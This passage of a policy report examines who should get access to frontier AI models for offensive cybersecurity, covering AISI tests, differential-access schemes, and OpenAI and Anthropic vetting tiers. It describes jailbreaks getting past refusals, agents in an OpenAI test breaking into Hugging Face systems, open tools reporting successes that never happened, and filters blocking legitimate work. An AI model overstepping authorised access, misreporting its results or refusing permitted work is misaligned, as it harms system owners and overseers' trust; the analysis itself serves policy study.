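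Even an honest operator would hold a lot of power, because it would own the strongest attacker, decide whose systems to test first and keep a list of unrepaired flaws in its customers' systems. Foreign governments and rival companies would have good reason not to use its service, and both the attacker and the list would be worth stealing.

### A five-step path for under £150

Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for misconfigurations (mistakes in how a system is set up) in the cloud platform where its researchers work. They tested a separate copy of the platform that had the same defences but no real data. The simulated attacker began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods: a model that only read the source code, an agent that attacked without supervision,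 and a model that needed a security researcher's approval for every action.

The unsupervised agent and the supervised model both found a serious misconfiguration that AISI hadn't known about. An ordinary user could chain five steps to get into other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. One model found this path for less than £150 in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the problem. During the exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

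The token bill excludes staff costs, which were probably higher. Reading the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most warnings marked "high" or "critical", but many of these were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort them, so this method took the most staff time.

The case is good evidence for letting a model attack instead of having it list possible flaws. It is weaker evidence that defenders must train the best attacker, because AISI used existing models and every one found something worth fixing. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of similar work on the public code of nine British government organisations, which produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The teams concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that checking and fixing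 flaws took more effort than finding them. Many owners could therefore get much of the benefit from models they can already buy. A stronger attacker would help most where owners have already fixed the flaws that ordinary models find.

### Would attackers get there anyway?

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that attack agents may be hard to train because attack records are scarce, labelling the data takes experts, and new attacks often differ from those in the training data. They see this as a reason for security and AI researchers to work together. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) finds that training on checkable results now gives the largest gains, but agents need a great many attempts to learn from because they seldom succeed in realistic settings. This partly undercuts the claim that attackers will develop strong agents anyway. If training a first-rate attack agent takes expensive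 cyber ranges and scarce expertise, most criminals can't do it themselves and will have to wait for somebody else's model.

Events since the paper appeared in February 2026 have weakened two other objections, that criminals might not adopt AI agents in large numbers and that AI progress might stall. Happe and colleagues report the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, in July 2026, and an automated intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry. In April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in attacking ability since it began testing.

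However, developing a capability further now can do harm even if attackers will eventually have it. The harm depends on when they get it, how strong it is and how many of them have it. Suppose criminals would have an equally good attacker in twelve months without any help, and a contained project lets defenders fix enough in that time to prevent four months' worth of damage. If thieves take the model after two months, criminals get it ten months early and the repairs prevent no damage. On these invented figures, the project does more good than harm only if the chance of theft is below about 29%. Zhuo and colleagues argue elsewhere that even closely guarded models leak, so they can hardly assume that the chance is small.

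Attackers can also benefit without stealing anything. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building AI for defence, such as tools that detect software flaws, may also speed up offensive capabilities. A paper that explains how to train an attacker also helps everyone who reads it. Happe and colleagues would put the attacking components of such research behind controlled access. They note that researchers often defended publication by saying their prototypes were too weak for real attacks, an excuse that fails as the underlying models improve. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) audited 54 such prototypes to see whether their makers had reduced the danger or only acknowledged it, and its title suggests that more had only acknowledged it.

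## The case for giving vetted defenders access first

A contained attacker helps only the owners whose systems its operator has time to test. People who favour vetted access would let defenders run the model themselves, starting with those whose work protects the most people, and keep it from attackers for as long as possible. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say in *Beyond Glasswing* that they coined the term "differential access" for this strategy in a May 2025 report. That report gives developers a procedure for deciding who should get a capability and on what terms.

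### Why not refuse everyone?

The 2025 report begins by objecting that developers usually restrict a capability according to the harm it could do, without asking whether important defenders could use it safely. Attackers can often get around the restriction with an open-weight, stolen or home-built model, while a security firm that obeys the terms of service can't. The report warns that attackers could then advance while defenders go without, a danger it calls an "offensive overhang".

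This argument is weaker while only one developer has the capability and guards it well, because attackers don't have it yet either. But any flaws that nobody fixes during that period will still be there when other models catch up. Ee and Kraprayoon put open-weight models about eight months behind the best ones, a slightly longer gap than AISI found. They compare restricting access to a quarantine, which gives people time to respond but doesn't cure the disease. If the chosen defenders don't use that time, the only effect of early access is to give thieves more places to steal the model from.

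### Three approaches and six steps

The report describes three approaches, from most to least open. Under Promote Access, a developer offers a capability widely, perhaps by publishing the model, and may add discounts or technical help for defenders it particularly wants to reach. This suits modest capabilities and those that people can already get elsewhere. Under Manage Access, the developer vets applicants and gives more access to those it trusts more. Under Deny by Default, only a select few get access. The report reserves this approach for extreme cases, such as a model that gives a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Even then, the developer should look for some way to help defenders.

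To choose among these approaches, a developer goes through six steps:

1. Assess the model's cyber capabilities, including what other developers could add to it.
2. Set a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software.
3. Rate the defenders who could serve that goal, and select some.
4. Settle on one of the three approaches, or a mixture.
5. Plan the support that defenders will need, such as early access, training or cheaper computing.
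6. Build the technical controls: identity checks, limits on what each user can do with the model, and monitoring.

The first step uses the model's skill as a proxy for its risk, because a full risk assessment would also have to cover attackers' motives, their costs and the state of everyone's defences. The report uses AISI's scale from 0 to 6, on which level 3 corresponds to a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, level 4 to an expert, and levels 5 and 6 to states. A model's overall score is its highest in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is rated 5. This rule is cautious but crude, because two models with the same score can give very different amounts of uplift if one of them needs an expert to operate it.

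### Ranking the defenders

The third step ranks defenders by criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on an organisation, whether because millions of people use its software or because it supplies something like electricity. Maturity is the organisation's ability to use the capability well and keep it secure. A developer might judge maturity from outside audits, past incidents and whether anyone on staff understands AI.

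Organisations that score high on both are Keystone Defenders. They include Apple, Microsoft, the large cloud companies and government cybersecurity agencies. Low-Maturity Critical Actors, such as many energy and water companies, matter just as much but lack the staff or systems to adopt the technology. The report would give these two groups priority. Force Multipliers, such as independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and academics, come next. They run nothing critical but can find flaws in widely used software. They are numerous and hard to supervise, so they would be among the first to lose access if a new model turned out to be much more dangerous.

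The dental booking company belongs to none of these groups, so it would get the ordinary model with the safeguards on. It would still benefit when the makers of its operating system or web server fixed their flaws, but no Keystone Defender would check its website's code.

### Those who need help most may qualify least

The report strongly recommends giving advanced access only to organisations that have reasonable security, no record of major regulatory violations, a way of overseeing how staff use the model, and experience in resolving incidents. Many hospitals, schools and small utilities are under constant attack from criminals but would struggle to meet these requirements. Some run industrial equipment that engineers designed decades ago and deliberately cut off from the internet. Regulated operators may have to document and assess every change, and few have anyone who could supervise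 an AI agent.

The proposed answer is to give access to small organisations' suppliers. A managed security provider, which monitors many customers' networks, could use the model on behalf of hundreds of these organisations, and so could the firms that make their security products. A water utility would get a better service without needing its own login. OpenAI adopted the same idea in its April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, promising to reach smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities through trusted intermediaries.

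Ee and Kraprayoon think security vendors have little incentive to build products for such a small and fragmented market, so they want governments to pay for some of the work. As an example, they cite an American health agency that is investing more than $40 million in tools to find and fix flaws in hospitals, with simulated hospitals to test them in. They also propose sending engineers to work inside organisations that can't install the tools themselves. Price is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, estimate that Anthropic's Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want access agreements to cover cheaper models too.

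A model that writes better exploits is also probably not what these organisations need most. The 2025 report examines five attacks or series of attacks on critical infrastructure. All five involved configuration mistakes, and three involved no major software flaw. A water utility might therefore benefit more from a modest model that checks settings than from a highly capable one that finds zero-days.

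### Schemes A to C

The report gives four examples of how a developer might put this into practice. The fourth, Scheme D, is adversarial testing as a service. The other three admit outside users:

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets in | How many | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote Access | Start-ups and established firms that make security products for critical infrastructure | Many | Early access and higher usage limits, with few checks |
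| B: authorisation for security researchers | Manage Access | Independent researchers and academics | Many, potentially tens of thousands | Help that a filter blocks for other users, such as writing exploits |
| C: rapid response force | Manage Access | Keystone Defenders | A smaller, trusted group | Joint work on finding and fixing flaws before software ships |

Scheme A is mainly a plan for getting products built. Governments would supply test sites where start-ups could try their tools without endangering a power station. Scheme B requires much more of the developer, which has to recognise requests for exploits, block them for most people and allow them for authorised users. Developers may hesitate because they fear liability if a researcher turns out to be a criminal. The report suggests that governments could grant developers legal protection if they maintain proper safeguards.

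Scheme C closely resembles Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos in April 2026. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the partners included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which fit the description the pair had given a year earlier. Such a group brings competitors together, so its members might want protection from competition law. That protection would need to be narrow, or it could entrench companies that are already large.

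### Three applicants for one model

Suppose a developer has a model that writes working exploits as well as a human expert, and a browser maker, an independent researcher and a rural water utility all apply for access.

The model scores 4 for exploits, and its lower scores elsewhere make no difference. The developer wants serious flaws in widely used software fixed before attackers have a comparable model, which already favours applicants who can repair such software or report flaws in it. The browser maker is a Keystone Defender because a flaw in its product exposes hundreds of millions of people, and it has a security team that can write the fix. The researcher is a Force Multiplier. She can show a long record of reporting flaws responsibly, but the baseline criteria fit her badly because they were plainly written for organisations. The utility is a Low-Maturity Critical Actor. It has one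 technician, who also looks after the phones, and it can't repair the software it buys.

Manage Access is the natural choice. The browser maker gets the model early and with few safeguards. The report suggests a standard 90-day period in which major software makers could use new tools on their own products. The researcher applies through a bug bounty programme, proves her identity and signs in with a hardware key. She can ask for an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but the model will still refuse to plan an attack on a named target. The utility gets no special access, but the developer gives access to the security company the utility employs and perhaps pays some of its costs.

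Monitoring is a problem even for the strongest applicant. To catch misuse, the developer wants to record what users ask and what the model answers. For the browser maker, those records would amount to a list of unfixed flaws in its own product, held by another company. That company may be a competitor, since Google makes both a browser and AI models. The report discusses encryption methods that would let a developer look for suspicious patterns without reading the contents, but it presents them as possibilities that need more research.

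If the next version of the model scored 6, the developer would probably move to Deny by Default. The researcher would lose her access, and the browser maker might keep its access only under much closer supervision.

### What the proposal leaves unsettled

The 2025 report concedes that security researchers have long valued openness and may resent a system that favours large organisations. It also concedes that nobody had worked out in enough detail which AI-enabled attacks to worry about most, which makes it hard to justify the cost of any particular scheme. AI may be the wrong remedy in some cases, because multi-factor authentication and careful software design prevent many attacks without it. Attackers will also adapt, perhaps by breaking into the systems of defenders the developer has approved. The report leaves aside an objection from some scholars of international relations, who think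 states may benefit from tolerating some cyberattacks because the attacks let them send signals without going to war.

Giving defenders access also doesn't fix flaws by itself. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that finding flaws faster can help attackers if the people who run the software can't keep up with the fixes. A hospital that operates all day, for example, can't restart its systems for every patch. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want tools that tell such operators which flaws matter and what to do when patching is impossible.

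### Who should decide?

In the 2025 report, the developer decides whom to admit, although it can ask an outside body to vet applicants. Most of the 2026 proposals keep some form of tiered access but differ on who should decide admission. OpenAI's plan sorts users by trust, need and the number of people their work protects, with stricter vetting for more permissive models. OpenAI opposes limiting such models to a handful of partners, but it keeps the decision about whom to admit. It invites the government to say which sectors matter most.

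The developer can act quickly and knows the model best, but it also sells to the applicants and does not have to explain a refusal. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model leaves defence dependent on "a vendor's private allocation decisions", and favours verified access for a wider group. The problem is worse outside the United States. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) observes that Anthropic's programme for Mythos included no African organisation and that no policy adopted in Nairobi or Pretoria could change this. Anthropic did offer the European Union access after talks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). For the countries left out, a company's customer list has much the same effect as an export control, a comparison that *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*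 (2026) also makes.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the American government to take the lead because it has secret intelligence about attackers and knows which suppliers its own agencies and the country's infrastructure depend on. They propose that it negotiate access to current and future models for priority agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does part of this. It rules out compulsory licensing, but developers can voluntarily give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the two sides choose those partners together. The order also tells officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

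Government involvement hasn't made the choice of who gets access first more transparent. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish the resulting framework and that the list of trusted partners remained unknown. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee it in public. In *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), the Internet Governance Project objects to government gatekeeping altogether and wants software developers to have broad access to the tools.

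Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would move decisions about access from developers to independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. An international standards body would publish the criteria, as one already does for internet protocols. The model sorts AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and full-scale frontier work, and sets conditions for the users of each tier. A system goes into the highest tier indicated by any one of its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose. An agent that writes exploits would probably fall into the top tier, which is for vetted organisations, so an independent researcher would need to gain access through the separate provision for auditors and red teams.

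An independent body has less reason to favour paying customers or one country's companies, but it could easily be too slow. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as AISI estimates, a body that took three months to certify a model and its users would use up about half the defenders' head start. It could save time by vetting people before the model exists. CREST already certifies individual penetration testers, and the 2025 report suggests that an independent body could accredit cyber experts similarly. A developer with a new model would then only have to check whether a researcher was on the register.

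## How the OpenAI and Anthropic access programmes work

For now, the companies that build the models also vet the people who want to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic run the two largest schemes. OpenAI began in February 2026 by inviting security professionals to apply, while Anthropic began in April by choosing about fifty organisations itself. By December each company had adopted part of the other's approach, and their rules had become fairly similar.

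### OpenAI's programme from February to November

OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from a programmer who wants to patch the code or from someone who wants to break in. Restrictions that consider only the request therefore hold up honest work, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well. It kept an invitation-only route for researchers who needed still more permissive models, and it offered $10 million in credits to security teams, favouring those with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

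GPT-5.4-Cyber followed in April. According to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*, OpenAI wanted access to be as broad as possible without opening the capability to everyone. It planned to adjust its safeguards after seeing how people used the model and tried to get around its restrictions.

In May OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained this model mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. OpenAI used a publicly known flaw to compare its three levels of access. The ordinary model refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted both requests.

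On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme, now part of Daybreak, into two tiers called Blue and Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red users. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that a select group of Red customers would get the model first and the rest over the following weeks.

### What Blue and Red users get

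OpenAI currently sets these rules for the two tiers and for everyone else:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Any customer | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Approved organisations |
| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code, threat modelling | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Penetration tests, red teaming, controlled vulnerability research |
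| General models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including Astra |
| Cyber-specific models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber for all, GPT-6 Cyber by separate approval |

OpenAI said in its August announcement that Blue removed the system-level safeguards. In its current rules, OpenAI instead offers "reduced refusals" and warns that some safeguards can still block a request, even for Red users.

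Individuals who want Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a hardware security key, a small device that proves who they are when they log in, so a thief can't get in with only their password. OpenAI turns off password logins and emailed codes on these accounts, and users who lose all their keys may lose the account. OpenAI first said individuals would need hardware keys from 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October.

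An organisation applies to OpenAI through an administrator, who may have to describe its security skills, the work it plans and the accounts it will use. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until the administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects, so a company can keep most of its employees on the ordinary safeguards. In the current tools, a user usually also has to select the permissions for each request. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup, and programs that call the model must connect from network addresses on an approved list.

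All users accept monitoring and legally attest to how they will use the models. OpenAI's policy treats a test that exceeds its authorisation as abuse, so a tester who strayed from the booking website into the card processor's systems would break OpenAI's terms as well as the law. Testers may work on a system they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they can't give the owner access to the model or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

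Blue has become less useful for people who want the newest models. In September OpenAI said a small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced security work, and access through Blue would follow. In November it extended early testing to more organisations and individual researchers, Shao reported. Under the current rules, Blue users get fewer refusals on Astra only if their employer also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 models require Red itself. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, so they generally have to use an older model or accept the standard safeguards.

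### What the completion rates count

OpenAI measured the effect of these permissions with an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test consists of requests for help with advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login. OpenAI reported these results in August:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
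| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test measures how often a model complies with a request, not how often the resulting exploit works, so the jump from 2.0% to 95.0% reflects a change in willingness and is weak evidence about skill. OpenAI did train GPT-5.6-Cyber to attack better, but it measured that with other tests.

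Removing the filters added only half a percentage point because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused almost everything in the test. The filters might have caught many of the same requests if the model had been willing to answer, but the test can't separate two safeguards that block the same thing. The test also covers the kind of work for which OpenAI created Red, while most Blue users want to do things like analyse malware or respond to a break-in. A test made up of those tasks would give a better idea of what Blue users gain than the 2.0% does.

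The 95.0% completion rate partly measures how well OpenAI serves professional testers, some of whom had complained about persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. It also indicates how much OpenAI depends on admitting the right people, because a request for an exploit can look the same whether or not the target's owner has agreed to the test. Someone who got into an approved account would probably find the model nearly as helpful as the account's rightful user does, unless OpenAI's monitoring caught the intrusion.

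The ordinary model's low completion rate applies to plain requests, but criminals may also use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model drop its refusals. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. These tests used different requests, so the results can't be compared directly with the completion rates. They suggest, though, that a model that refuses nearly every plain request may still comply with many disguised ones.

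### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

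According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. One is to find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. The other is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Critical models need safeguards during development as well as before release, because such a model could do serious damage inside the company training it. The dangers include malicious customers and actions by the model that nobody authorised.

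OpenAI first treated a model as High in February. The next month, GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI's protections now include trained refusals, filters and later investigation of suspicious accounts. Although OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to attack, the model reached High but not Critical.

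OpenAI classified Astra as the first Critical model on 1 September, partly because in expert-led tests it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Among other changes, it added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task and made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that looked risky. OpenAI admitted that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

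OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, after agents in one of its tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and resumed the main one on 28 August under stricter security requirements.

A Critical rating therefore delays a model's public release but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and it decided that Astra's were. GPT-6 Cyber is harder to fit into this scheme. Riley describes it as an Astra model, and OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most security tasks, so it is presumably at the Critical level too. But trained refusals can't do much to stop a malicious user of a cyber-specific model, so OpenAI has to rely mainly on vetting, monitoring and the remaining filters.

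### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a more restrictive approach at first. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on 7 April that eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans to offer this model to the public, but it wanted to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

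In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The main test for selection, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was how much damage an attack on the organisation's code could do. For most of the newcomers, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

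This test resembles the criticality rating in the 2025 report on differential access, and it is easy to defend when there are few places. But outsiders can't easily check an estimate of how many people an attack would affect, and the company is assessing its own potential customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had by then spent two months lobbying for places. Anthropic didn't think a chosen group would be enough. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, and thought other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months.

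### One model under two names

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the general public. About a week later it publicly launched Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but blocked dual-use security work.

Anthropic had said that a good safeguard must be both strong and precise, but Fable 5's was deliberately imprecise. Dianne Penn, who led product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being conservative and that some legitimate security work would be routed away from the model. The two positions can be reconciled if the professionals blocked by the filter can apply for Mythos, but Mythos had no open application process at that point. The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. By August the company was expanding access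 again.

That month Anthropic also began to offer Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can give a model their own instructions. In Claude Security, a product for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic was also working with security firms to build the model into their products on similar terms.

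This resembles adversarial testing as a service, but it is easier to offer to thousands of customers because it needs no agreed test dates or access to a live system. It is also a much weaker test, because the customer learns about flaws in its code but not whether an intruder could get past its staff or reach the data through a badly configured server.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened a fuller application process on 6 October. It had previously run a single level of reduced safeguards for its Opus and Sonnet models, and now added Mythos and divided access into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out as follows:

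| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration tests, red teaming, adversary emulation, writing exploits | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
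| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

Anthropic provides the same model in each tier and changes only the security safeguards. In every tier, it prohibits certain acts, including extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline and anything that causes physical damage. The ban on causing physical damage could matter to someone testing a power grid.

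Higher tiers have stricter security requirements. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys, the secret codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it must also use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds a single company login and malware protection on every device. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work.

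Red Team applicants must supply evidence that Anthropic can check. A testing firm can qualify with CREST or CHECK accreditation, for example, or with recent public credit for finding a flaw. An in-house team must show, among other things, that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic doesn't promise to admit everyone who meets the criteria.

Anthropic also says it may refuse an organisation if local law could force the organisation to hand over its access, or if the capability might end up elsewhere. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government helps review each new application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move to that tier without a new review for current models, so the organisations Anthropic hand-picked in the spring have kept a head start over those that had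 to apply.

### How the booking company's testers would fare

Suppose the two people who tested the booking company run their own small firm, with no accreditation or public credits. Under Anthropic's rules for such firms, the business must be at least a year old and publish information about its testing services. It needs at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security, so both partners must have one. They must also supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. Then they must apply again for permission to work for clients. As a managed service, they would run the model themselves and give the owner only a finished report they had reviewed.

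The partners would apply to OpenAI for Red as a business. OpenAI's rules are less specific about evidence. The company weighs identity, trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely, so a two-person firm would have little idea of its chances. If approved, the partners could use GPT-5.6-Cyber on the booking website with the owner's permission, but they would need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

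An independent researcher would get less access. Both companies would consider her for the lower tier, where she could analyse malware or check a flaw, but neither accepts individual applications for the tier intended for offensive work. OpenAI says a few individuals may have Red access as an exception. The 2025 report on differential access described a scheme in which thousands of independent researchers would have permission to write exploits (Scheme B). So far the two companies have reserved most of that permission for organisations, which can supervise their staff and have more to lose if someone misbehaves.

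### Broad admission or a chosen group

OpenAI based its case for broad access partly on its own tests, described in the GPT-5.6 system card, which suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, wide access should help defenders more than attackers for a while, but OpenAI warned that this advantage might shrink as models became better at attacking.

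That apparently happened with Astra, and OpenAI responded by limiting the model's advanced security uses to a small group. It then did the same with GPT-6 Cyber. These limits are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated opposition to confining such models to a handful of partners, unless the small group is only a first stage, as OpenAI says it is. The expansion to all Red customers will be a fair test of that claim, because those customers have already passed a stricter check than Blue users.

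Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. It started with a chosen group because it lacked adequate safeguards, and opened applications once it had better ones. Its published criteria for Red Team Access are now more objective than OpenAI's. An applicant can check whether it has the right accreditation, but can only guess how OpenAI will judge its contribution to security. The drawback is that a dishonest applicant also knows exactly which documents to obtain.

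On this evidence, the best policy may be to start by hand-picking organisations and later switch to published criteria. When a model is much better than anything attackers have, a developer can pick a few organisations quickly and watch them closely. Published criteria take longer to apply but can serve thousands of applicants, and they become more important as rival models catch up and leaving defenders out does more harm. But neither company has committed to a date or a measurable condition for making the switch, so a small group could keep its privileges for as long as the developer finds that convenient.

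The companies differ more in what they offer. OpenAI trains separate models to be better at attacking, while Anthropic removes safeguards from its general models for approved users. Google seems to have tried both approaches. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* mentions Google's restricted access to a model called Flash Cyber, and observes that businesses without special approval now get less capability than the leading developers know their models have. Google's Fairwind Program more recently began offering vetted defenders the company's leading general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the security guardrails.

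## The case for open attack tools and open models

Every access programme so far relies on a company or a government to decide who counts as a defender. Supporters of openness would let anyone have an attack simulator, including independent researchers, whom both companies exclude from their offensive tiers. Some supporters have a commercial interest, such as Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Red Hat, which sells open-source software. Others are security engineers, academics and volunteers who just want to use the tools.

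### Open tools and open-weight models

"Open" can describe the attack tool or the model it uses. Anyone can download an open tool, but many of these tools send their requests to a gated model, which runs on its developer's servers. OECD's *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code* (2026) describes one such tool, which uses Anthropic's coding agent to run penetration tests. Other open tools run an open-weight model on the user's own machines.

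| | Open tool with a gated model | Open tool with an open-weight model on the user's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a request | The model's developer | Nobody outside, once the user removes any refusals |
| Who can cut off the model | The developer, or a government that orders it to | Nobody |
| Where test data goes | To the developer or its hosting company | Nowhere |
| What the user can examine | The tool and its logs | The tool, its logs and the model's parameters |

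The developer's refusals offer less protection than the table suggests. Shahriar and colleagues note that a model inside an agent may carry out a task it would often refuse if a user asked directly. But the developer can still close an account or strengthen the safeguards later.

### What the open agents can do

Academics published PentestGPT in 2024 as an assistant that suggested the next step to a human tester. Its second version works by itself. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version completed up to 91% of 104 web security challenges, against 61% for the best earlier tool. It also took over four of the five machines in a simulated corporate network, at a median cost of $28.50 per attempt. In a live hacking competition in 2025, it broke into 10 of 13 new machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants.

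The team from Singapore, Australia and China that built it released the code, but ran it on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The choice of model matters. When Deng and colleagues gave five older tools a newer OpenAI model, the tools' scores on the web challenges rose from 27–39% to 40–49%, and the gap between the best and worst narrowed. So a defender with an open tool but no access to a strong model is still at a disadvantage.

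In *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues compared 13 open tools, mostly using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two ordinary coding agents with brief instructions scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised tools. This helps the case for openness, because banning the specialised tools would achieve little if a common programming assistant can do the same work. But eight of the 13 tools reported at least one success that hadn't happened. A security team would catch the error quickly, but the owner of the booking company might pay someone to fix a hole that doesn't exist.

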